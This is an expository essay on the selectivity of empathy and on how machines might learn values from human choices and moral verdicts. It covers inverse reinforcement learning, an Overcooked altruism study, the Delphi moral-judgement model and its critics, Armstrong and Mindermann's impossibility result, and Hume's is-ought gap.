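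A language model told what to consider may still be influenced by other things. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), language models divided money among requests for aid. With plain instructions, the median funding gap between requests that blamed wider circumstances and requests that blamed the applicant was $165. The gap rose to $381 when the prompt asked who most deserved support, which makes sense if blame affects what people deserve. It also rose, to $280, when the prompt asked who would benefit most, even though someone who caused their own trouble may benefit just as much from the money.

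*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) reports that models gave more culturally grounded replies to a woman from a Confucian culture and focused on solving the problem for a man from an English-speaking one. Treating them differently could be tact or stereotyping, depending on what each of them wanted.

### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that selectivity makes empathy a poor moral guide. By "empathy" he mainly means affect sharing. One of his examples, which Zaki retells, is "Baby Jessica", a child who became trapped in a well. Television viewers sent hundreds of thousands of dollars, while countless other people were suffering without any such attention. The argument runs roughly as follows:

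1. People empathise more with those who are near, visible or like themselves.
2. Their empathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering.
3. Empathy influences whom they help.
4. Someone's suffering matters just as much if they are distant, unseen or different, and the suffering of many matters more than the suffering of one.
5. People would do better to rely on concern for others together with reasoning about costs and benefits.

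Therefore, empathy is a poor guide to whom to help.

There is fairly good evidence that empathy favours people like oneself, and Sheri's case suggests empathy affects who gets help. People offered the same amount for one child as for eight, which fits the claim about numbers. The claim about visibility is weaker now that the identifiable-victim effect has failed to replicate. The premise about whose suffering matters is a moral one, and none of these experiments tests it.

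Whether people would do better without empathy depends partly on how they behave when they try to set it aside. When Small and colleagues taught participants about the identifiable-victim effect, participants gave less to the identified victim and no more to anyone else, so total giving fell. This is a problem for Bloom's argument, because thinking about the effect made people less generous without making them fairer. But the failed replication is a reason to doubt this result too.

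The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Bloom, arguing in *Against Empathy* (2011) that moral judgement doesn't need empathy at all. Someone can condemn tax evasion, for instance, without sharing the feelings of any victim. He adds that empathy's biases can do harm, and he would base morality on emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration instead. Yet people are selective in their anger and disgust too. Zaki cites research in which people who felt disgust judged actions to be wrong without any rational basis. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) replies that moral competence involves more than judgement, so people might still need empathy to be good even if they can judge right and wrong without it.

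### Replies to Bloom and Prinz

Zaki thinks people often fail to empathise because they don't want to. He cites experiments by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne in which people felt less compassion for eight victims than for one only when they expected to be asked for money. Other studies found that people empathised more, even with outsiders, when they believed their peers did. People who thought of empathy as something they could develop were also more willing to try to empathise. If motives partly limit empathy, changing those motives could help people empathise more widely.

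This is a good reply to the claim that empathy must always favour insiders. But people who widen their empathy need to know how far to widen it. Zaki wants them to align it with their principles, and he accepts that utilitarian principles are the better guide for policy. Empathy would then help people act on decisions they had already made from their principles. He argues that feeling makes people act more readily and get more out of helping, but neither benefit obviously applies to a program. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defends a larger role for empathy, as part of moral judgement itself, provided that people regulate it.

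Zoe Fowler, Kyle Law and Brendan Gaesser studied what people think of unequal empathy. *Against Empathy Bias* reports their two studies with 604 participants recruited online. One study concerned hungry people nearby and abroad, and the other concerned a relative and an acquaintance, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Empathy and a good Samaritan experiment* (2021). Participants thought it more moral to feel empathy for someone close than for someone distant, but most moral to feel it equally for both.

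Their approval may be less even-handed outside a survey. Neuroscience News' *Empathy May Be in the Eye of the Beholder* describes research by Andre Wang and Andrew Todd in which people's opinion of an empathiser depended on whom she empathised with. In any case, Fowler and colleagues' finding that many people value equal empathy is descriptive. It would support Bloom's view of whose suffering matters only if we also assume that people's considered opinions on such questions are correct.

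Another reply is that the criticism applies mainly to affect sharing, not to concern or understanding. Prinz himself says that concern does somewhat better than empathy, though he thinks it also has limited use. Batson argues in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people can feel concern for someone unlike themselves if they value that person's welfare. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical reasoning versus empathic bias*, also deny that people have to choose between empathy and fair giving.

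But the experiments suggest that concern and understanding can be biased too. Batson defines empathy as an emotion directed at another person's welfare, and in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011) Prinz remarks that "concern" might be a better word for it. So concern probably led participants to move Sheri up the list and pass over the other children. Majumder and colleagues' participants also reported less concern for the Russian child. On understanding, Hou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pum Kommattam and others, whose title, *Perceived to feel less*, refers to how people judge the emotions of other ethnic groups. An observer who underestimates how much a stranger is suffering could give the stranger too little help even while treating everyone's suffering as equally important.

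### When selectivity counts as a bias

Psychologists usually call these patterns biases, but the experiments only measured how people's responses differ between targets. Calling the difference a bias also requires believing that the responses should have been equal, or should have followed need or the order of the list. Small and colleagues state such a belief when they write that valuing lives equally is "straightforwardly normative" from a utilitarian perspective. In *How the case against empathy overreaches*, Riana Betzler objects that critics of empathy move too quickly from evidence about what people feel to claims about the role empathy ought to play.

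A mother who sits up all night with her sick daughter, but not with a stranger's, is also selective, and many people would think less of her if she weren't. They might still object if she worked at Sheri's charity and moved her daughter to the top of the list. The experiments can't explain why one kind of favouritism seems acceptable and the other doesn't.

These experiments also don't show which response is wrong. An American who offers more for an American child than for a Russian one may be giving too little to the Russian child, too much to the American one, or the right amount to both. Batson's supervisors are a clearer case, since they favoured one worker and then agreed that favouritism was unfair. Batson's results don't show whether a programmer should build a program that copies the supervisors' choices, and so shows favouritism, or one that copies their judgement and condemns it.

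## Learning values from people's choices and moral verdicts

A programmer can have a machine learn its aims from people's choices or from their moral verdicts. A machine that learns from choices infers people's goals, then adopts those goals or helps people achieve them. One that learns from verdicts imitates people's judgments of right and wrong.

### Working out a reward from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward a person is pursuing from the choices they make. It reverses the method used for the robot that shared a grid with a cat, where programmers supplied the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. The food-truck program did much the same, but its makers only wanted it to match observers' ratings, whereas here the machine also acts on the reward it infers.

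A common version assumes that people choose by the softmax rule. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, simulates how somebody with that reward would behave, and compares this with what people did. If people visit a situation more often than the simulated person does, the algorithm raises the reward for that situation. It repeats these steps until the two sets of behaviour roughly match.

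Suppose players in a cooking game fetch 2,958 onions, give 476 to a neighbour and put the other 2,482 in their own pots. If each trip were a single choice and β were 1, the reward for sharing minus the reward for cooking would be ln(476 ÷ 2,482), or about −1.65. If β were 2, the gap would be half as large, so even this simple estimate depends on how rational the programmer assumes people are.

Inferring what the players want lets a machine plan a new route in a kitchen where the stove is in a different place, which it couldn't do by copying their moves directly.

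### Serving a reward the machine doesn't know

A robot that infers that a man likes tea should help him get tea, rather than make a cup for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game between a human and a robot. Both aim to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio favoured this method for their empathetic machine.

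The shared score gives the human a reason to teach. Classical methods assume that a person does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this isn't always the human's best choice in the cooperative game. A woman who wants her laundry sorted by fabric might start by putting two shirts of the same colour on different piles. That may not be the fastest way to sort, but it shows the robot that colour isn't what matters, so it can sort the rest properly. The robot can also choose actions that help it learn.

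Teaching well is hard, though. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns, so some people may find an ordinary demonstration easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculations much faster and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human's best strategy still included teaching.

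The robot in this game learns what the human wants by watching her, but it doesn't learn to care about her that way. It helps her because its designers defined its score to be the same as hers. Albarracin and colleagues' agents didn't learn their λ either.

### Altruism learned from onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether a machine could learn how generous a group is. They recruited 300 US adults, 110 of whom identified as Latino and 190 as White. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more.

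Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs each made onion soup in their own half of a kitchen. Each soup earned its chef 10 points, and a round lasted 60 seconds. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove and the other chef's were far away. The participant could leave an onion on a "bridge" between the two halves, which helped the other chef but used up time. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

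Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically reliable, but people varied much more within each group (the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21). Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers mention gender and politics as other influences on how people played. Gender might therefore explain part of the 0.10 gap, or the gap might be larger once gender is taken into account.

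In the second round, participants took the disadvantaged side, and half of them met a chef who shared onions. Those participants shared considerably more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it complicates the idea of learning people's values from a minute of play. The researchers trained their machines only on the first round, so the reward they recovered would have been out of date for many participants by the third.

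The training data were the 2,958 onion trips in the example above. The researchers described each moment of play with 18 numbers, such as where the chef was standing and whether the other chef had an onion, and a small neural network learned how much reward to attach to each moment. They trained one agent on the Latino participants' trips and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a third agent on only the trips that ended in sharing and a fourth on only those that didn't. The agent trained on Latino data valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White data. This was also true, without further training, in six new kitchen layouts, including some where sharing meant a longer walk than cooking.

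The researchers then tried a more ambitious transfer. An agent starts with 5 units of money and meets another agent with 2. Both have to pay 1 or 2 units at every step. The first agent's occasional salary just about covers its expenses on average, while the second agent's comes nowhere near. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Its reward came from two numbers learned in the kitchen, plus a penalty for running out of money:

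| Agent | Value of the other agent having something | Value of having something itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on trips without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Trained on Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Trained on trips with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The agent trained on Latino data donated more often than the one trained on White data. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out, although nobody had programmed this sensible behaviour directly. But the direction of the difference between them was almost inevitable. The researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" should become "the other agent has money", and an agent that gives this a weight of 0.27 is very unlikely to donate less than one that gives it 0.08. The researchers therefore did the hard part of the transfer themselves, which is recognising that onions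 and money are alike in the relevant way.

Nobody has checked whether the human participants would donate in the same pattern either. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this in future, and say a mismatch would mean the machine was culturally misaligned. They cite a finding that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so generosity in one setting may be a poor guide to generosity in another. They also note that they studied only two groups and one simple behaviour, that players earned no money for making soup and so lost little by sharing, and that a machine which learns from a community could learn its prejudices. In a University of Washington (2025) article about the study, Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it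 there, but the onion experiment is far from supporting that. Group members also differed so much in generosity that an agent with the group's average might suit few of them.

A generous agent still has to know what the other person wants. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates what each chef in an *Overcooked* kitchen wants for itself separately from how much it cares about its partner. The researchers could then set a machine partner's altruism to any level. Raising it made the chefs better off under their method, but under a rival method it brought no benefit and sometimes left the chefs worse off.

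Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't ask participants what they believed or intended. A player who put an onion on the bridge may have wanted to help, hoped for a favour in return, or just wanted the calls for help to stop.

### Delphi

Asking people for verdicts avoids some of this guesswork, because they say outright what they think is right. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was the best-known attempt to build a machine from such verdicts. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short judgement. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report its answers that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

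Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgements from several older collections. In these, paid online workers had judged short descriptions, many based on posts from the forum site Reddit. The workers were mostly white, educated Americans. They gave fewer than 1.7 million opinions, because software created additional entries from existing ones. For instance, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new statement as false.

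Delphi started as a language model with 11 billion parameters that already had extra training on common-sense questions. The researchers then trained it to produce the workers' judgements. On 1,000 situations it hadn't seen, other workers accepted its answers 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same test without examples to learn from, and 82.8% with some. Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test after training on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgements. The original language model apparently already had most of what Delphi needed, and the rest of the data made it somewhat more reliable.

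Like the scores for programs that label faces, 92.8% measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels or others like them. The figure is also an average over mostly ordinary situations, and the public soon tried stranger ones. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi said it was okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. It also gave racist and sexist answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Nautilus reported that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". The researchers found similar faults themselves. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi was too ready to excuse running a red light when the driver was in a hurry. Delphi also described eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many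 people find it offensive.

Some of these errors look like the wording effects that GPT-4o and EmoLLaMa showed. An excuse such as "in a hurry" often makes a small offence more forgivable, and a model that has learned this pattern may use it where a person would see that it doesn't apply. The left-hand error has a different cause, since American judgements teach a model little about customs elsewhere.

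### Whether Delphi describes or prescribes

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, one that predicts what people would say about an action. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended. They consider such systems "unsafe at any accuracy", meaning that even perfect accuracy would not make them safe.

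Their reply is right about the public version of Delphi. The website showed users "It's wrong", which is a different claim from "most of the workers we paid would call this wrong". But this is a fault in how Delphi reported its predictions, and a programmer could largely fix it by showing users the claim about the workers instead, ideally with the percentage who disagreed.

Talat and colleagues' objection to averaging still applies after that change, at least for anyone who wants to use the answers as guidance. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close, because the ox has an actual weight and people's errors tend to cancel out. They argue that moral questions have no measurable answer of this kind. An average moral opinion tends to reflect whatever most people currently accept, and they point out that in parts of Europe this includes prejudice against Roma. On their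 account, a society improves its moral views through argument, and nobody can argue with a model that doesn't give reasons. They also worry about responsibility. If a company acts on Delphi's answer and someone suffers for it, the workers who supplied the judgments never saw the case, and the model can't be held responsible.

They also criticise the data. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice rather than a moral judgement. They would prefer designers to build in specific protections rather than teach machines ethics, as carmakers do when they fit seat belts. This works for dangers that designers can foresee, but Jiang and colleagues started from the worry that AI systems already make decisions too varied for anyone to list all the harms in advance.

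### The 2025 version

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The preprint's summary referred to teaching machines "moral sense", while the new one describes a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the US. The researchers say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also report that GPT-4 scored 79.5% on their test when given no examples, below Delphi, although newer models may do better.

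The paper relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 discovering people's moral principles by collecting their judgements of many cases and looking for patterns. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", revising judgements and principles in light of each other. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as the half of this process that starts from judgements.

To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the resulting statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. They think Delphi had learned that people aspire to more equality than exists. If so, some of the original "errors" may be accurate descriptions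 of the world, since a homeless person often can't exercise a right that people agree she should have.

They then tried to correct Delphi in two ways. First, they asked workers for new judgements on queries it had handled badly, many of them about race and gender, which reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined its predictions with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined system breaks a situation such as genocide for the greater good into parts, collects judgements of each part from Delphi and from the rules, and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on provocative questions from the public and 2 points worse on the Norm Bank.

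The researchers reasonably count this as progress. But they could recognise Delphi's biases only by comparing its answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard from outside the Norm Bank. Gert's rules also came from outside it. If the only aim were to agree with the workers, a biased answer that they shared would count as correct.

### A learner with conflicting teachers

Delphi treated its workers' judgements as a single body of common sense, but a child hears conflicting judgements from people she trusts to different degrees, and also sees how those people act. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how she might use this evidence to learn how much weight to give different people's welfare.

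Their model represents a person's values as weights on other people's welfare, and the weights can be recursive. If Ann gives Ben's satisfaction a weight of 0.5, and Ben gives his sister's a weight of 0.4, then Ann indirectly gives the sister's a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if she has never met her. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019) argues that we learn moral concepts by inferring the motives behind what people do, since nothing we see or hear is labelled as moral. In the model, a child can't see people's weights, so she uses Bayes' rule to infer them from actions and judgements. She also infers more general patterns, such as "family counts more than strangers", which let her apply what she has learned to people she has never met.

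She then has to settle on her own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that two pressures shape them, one to agree with the people around her and one to be consistent with her own attachments. Suppose her father gives strangers a weight of 0.2, her mother gives them 0.6, and she trusts her mother three times as much. A simple weighted average gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. If she then makes a close friend from a group her parents distrust, the second pressure may raise the weight she gives the whole group. When she has children, they will learn from her new weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their model can explain how a society's values can change greatly within a few generations, and this is one way that could happen.

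The model describes moral learning better than an average over anonymous workers does, because it represents who said what and how much the learner trusts them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) adapted the approach to learn from people's judgements about what self-driving cars should do. But a programmer who used this approach to set a machine's aims would have to decide how much the machine should trust each teacher. A learner would learn to give strangers nothing if both parents gave them nothing and the learner never became attached to a stranger.

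### The nurse and the last painkiller

Inferring weights from actions has another difficulty, which more observation may not remove. Suppose a nurse has one painkiller left and gives it to the patient who is crying loudest. Her choice has at least three possible explanations, and a machine built to continue her work would treat a silent patient in worse pain differently under each.

| What she wants | How she errs | What the machine should do about the silent patient |
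|---|---|---|
| To relieve pain that people express | She doesn't | Put him after the louder patients, unless he speaks up |
| To relieve everyone's pain equally | She mistakes noise for pain | Give him the painkiller |
| To have a quiet ward | She doesn't | Leave him alone, and avoid asking questions that might start him complaining |

If each explanation gives a 90% chance that she treats the loudest patient, we can't use Bayes' rule to tell them apart, even after a hundred nights of the same behaviour.

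Watching her in new situations may not settle what she cares about. The machine could show her a chart of how much pain each patient is in. If she switches to the silent patient, she may have cared about everyone's pain all along and misjudged it, or she may care only about expressed pain and treat a number on a chart as an expression of it. If she stays with the loud patient, she might still care about everyone's pain equally but distrust the chart. The machine could also offer her earplugs. If she puts them in and stops attending to the loud patient, she may have only wanted quiet, or she may no longer hear the sound she relies on to find people in pain.

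Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the behaviour π that the machine has observed:

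p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes this equation true, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. So even a machine that knew what the nurse would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward on that evidence alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about machines that receive corrupted rewards. By that result, if a machine makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

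### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and describe three very short explanations of any behaviour. For the nurse, they would be:

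- She wants nothing at all, and treats the loudest patient by reflex.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks the action she wants least.

All three explanations are absurd, but each contains little more information than a description of her behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these three. The sensible explanation, that she cares about pain and mistakes noise for it, must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

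Absurd explanations of a real nurse's complicated behaviour can be almost as short as the sensible one. Somebody who knows that she wants to relieve pain can predict thousands of her actions without listing them. But a program can use this sensible explanation to generate her behaviour, then add a line declaring that the behaviour is exactly what she wants. The same trick can reverse her values. If the sensible explanation is (p, R), a planner that always does the opposite, paired with the opposite reward, predicts all the same actions and takes only a few more symbols to write. A machine that relied on simplicity would therefore have little reason to conclude that the nurse is kind and makes some mistakes, rather than that she is cruel and fails every time she tries to do harm.

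This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language that made the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and admit that nobody has settled what that means. Still, a designer who picked a language because it favoured sensible explanations would, in effect, be making an assumption about people.

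### Assumptions about mistakes, and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what the nurse wants. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what sort of creature a person is. A programmer can give a machine such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative" and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. (Even a correct account of what the nurse wants would leave open whether she ought to want it.)

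The usual assumption is the softmax rule, which treats mistakes as random slips. It works well on many simple tasks but badly for the nurse, because if patients' noise misleads her, it misleads her in the same way every night. If a machine assumed that she had a 10% chance of slipping and treating the wrong patient on any given night, it would put the chance of her doing so 20 nights in a row at 0.1²⁰, and would become almost certain that she prefers loud patients.

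Programmers can also model particular mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose programs estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Such a program could allow for the possibility that loud patients seem to be in more pain than they are. Programmers would then need to find out how common that mistake is, which they can't learn from the nurse's choices alone. Psychologists could measure it by comparing nurses' estimates of crying patients' pain with the patients' own reports.

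It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* player who picks up only tomatoes when onion soup would score better. The researchers train their agents with partners who have many such preferences, so that the agents will help with tomato soup and not spoil it. This is considerate if the player dislikes onions, but if she has misunderstood the scoring, it would be more helpful to tell her that onion soup scores better.

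The machine could ask the nurse. If she says she had no idea the silent patient was in such pain and would have treated him first had she known, that is good evidence that she cares about pain and misjudged his. The proof technically covers speech too, because talking is also behavior, and a nurse who only wanted quiet might say the same thing to seem kind. But the assumption that people are usually sincere when they have little to gain by lying is much easier to defend and check than the assumption that they never misjudge pain. Her private remarks to a colleague, her regret when she sees the chart and what she does on the next shift could all support or undermine what she says.

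The cooperative game helps for a similar reason, since the nurse would be trying to show the machine what she wants. But the game can't correct errors she doesn't know she is making. If she believes the loudest patients are in the most pain, she will teach the machine to listen for crying.

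## The argument that observation alone cannot say what ought to be done

Suppose a machine has questioned the nurse, shown her the pain chart and established that she wants to relieve everyone's pain but mistakes noise for pain. Its designers still have to decide whether it ought to help her. They would probably say yes without noticing the decision, because relieving pain is plainly a good aim. If she wanted a quiet ward instead, they would notice that they had to judge whether her aim was good.

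More observation would not have made the decision for them, according to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Data about human empathy record what people feel, infer, choose and condemn.
2. Claims about what people feel, infer, choose and condemn are descriptive.
3. No normative conclusion follows validly from descriptive premises alone.
4. So no conclusion about what a machine ought to do follows validly from the data alone.
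5. Designers who want a machine to act on the data therefore need a bridge premise, which is a normative premise that makes such a conclusion follow.

An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when all its premises are true. "Most people feel sorry for her, so her friends ought to help her" isn't valid, because someone could accept the premise and consistently deny the conclusion. It becomes valid if we add a bridge premise, such as "People ought to help anyone most people feel sorry for". This particular premise is weak, because most people can feel sorry for a swindler with a sad story.

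### Hume's complaint and Prior's tea-drinkers

The claim about validity goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complains that writers on morality slip from claims about what is the case into claims about what ought to be, without explaining how an "ought" can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

Shortly before this passage, Hume compares a child who murders a parent with an oak sapling that grows up and kills the tree it came from. The relation is the same in both cases, but nobody blames the sapling. He concludes that the wrongness of the murder comes from the disapproval people feel when they think about it, and isn't a relation that reason could discover. So he would have agreed with Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio that moral judgement depends on feeling, but he still wanted an explanation of the step to "ought".

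Hume did not prove that nobody could supply one. Logicians have since looked for a proof, and in 1960 Arthur Prior made the search harder with this argument:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference from "Tea-drinking is common in England" to "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is valid, because "A or B" follows from A. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents it as half of a dilemma. If the conclusion is normative, then a normative claim follows from a descriptive premise about tea. If it isn't normative, we can use it as a descriptive premise, add "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and validly conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

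Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, escapes the dilemma by sorting claims according to what happens to them when moral standards change and every other fact stays the same. In her logic, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which all is as it should be. A change of standards is a change in which worlds count as ideal. Such a change can turn "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" from true to false, so that claim is normative. It can't affect how much tea the English drink. If Γ is a set of descriptive premises and φ is a normative conclusion, her theorem is:

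Γ does not entail φ, unless φ stays true under every change of standards whenever Γ is true

Suppose that an argument's premises are descriptive and true, and that some change of standards would make its conclusion false. The premises would stay true after the change because they are descriptive. The argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If the English drink tea, his either-or sentence is true whatever the standards imply about New Zealanders. His second argument doesn't start from purely descriptive premises. If the English don't drink tea, the either-or sentence is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, and that depends on the standards.

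The exception allows only conclusions that give no guidance to anyone who accepts the premises, though it may look like a cheat. Singer (2015) makes this point central in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*. He thinks the gap concerns "relevantly" normative conclusions, which are about how the actual world ought to be. Pigden tests Prior's first argument by replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", and the argument is still valid.

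### Counterexamples with more content

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If so, "The nurse cannot be at two bedsides at once" entails that it is false that she ought to be. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, goes further and argues that whatever is necessary is obligatory, so Hume's law is false as usually stated. Russell's exception covers both cases. The conclusion about the nurse could clear her of blame for the bedside she didn't reach, but it can't help her choose between the two, because she could go to either.

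John Searle's counterexample of 1964 begins with a man who says "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". The man has therefore made a promise, so he has put himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics reply that Searle assumes, without saying so, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle thought this was part of what "promise" means. But then observation can show only that the man's neighbours treat his words as binding, which an anthropologist could report without calling them a promise in Searle's sense.

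The same problem arises with the invented word "flurg", which means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. Singer discusses this example, which Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg. This doesn't help Lauren, who can't tell whether swearing is flurging until she knows whether she ought to avoid it in front of children. Singer compares "flurg" to ordinary words such as "obnoxious", which both describe and condemn. Surveys about empathy contain plenty of such words. If four of five workers label a sacking by text message "cruel", the dataset records their judgement but doesn't establish that the sacking was wrong.

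### Evidence without proof

This argument doesn't make morality a matter of opinion. Pigden points out that we can't validly deduce substantive claims about the future from claims about the past either, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future can't be true. The argument also holds if, as many philosophers believe, two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. All the descriptive facts together would then fix the moral ones, but the claim connecting them wouldn't be a truth of logic, so somebody who knew every descriptive fact would still need to know the connection.

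The comparison also suggests an objection. People predict the future from the past, even though the past doesn't logically guarantee their predictions. A defender of Delphi could say that moral verdicts are likewise evidence of what is right, even if they never prove it.

People's moral verdicts may be evidence of what is right, but only if those people tend to judge correctly. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, raise this difficulty about a program that learned from the judgements of professional ethicists. To check whether the experts usually judge correctly, we would need another way to identify correct judgements. We can easily check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but we can check an ethicist's only against moral views we already hold, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. That check is sensible, but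 it relies on a normative premise.

### What observation does contribute

Another of Prior's examples, which Singer also discusses, shows more closely how facts and principles work together. From "Undertakers are church officers" it follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be. In the same way, "The silent patient is in the worst pain" entails that if the nurse ought to treat the worst pain first, she ought to treat the silent patient first. To act on this, she has to decide whether to treat the worst pain first and, if so, find out who is in the worst pain.

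Kim and colleagues divide the work in much this way. They use ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three, applies this to a man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. Their principle requires that he could rationally believe his reasons would still hold if everybody with those reasons did the same. If everybody did, the shop would install security and he wouldn't get away with it, so the theft is wrong. The prediction about the shop is a factual claim, and they suggest that a poll could give a first estimate of what it is rational to believe about it.

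For many principles, the missing facts are about what people feel. An employer may accept that nobody should humiliate an employee, yet not realise that a text message would do so. People's moral opinions can be among the missing facts too. Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India could have led even a guest who firmly believed in respecting his hosts to offend them.

### Bridge premise: machines should have the values people show

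The most obvious premise linking observation to what ought to be done is that machines ought to have the values we observe in people. Designers who write their own principles impose them on everyone who uses the machine, and copying people's values seems to avoid this. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, and that a machine which followed them would avoid many malicious goals.

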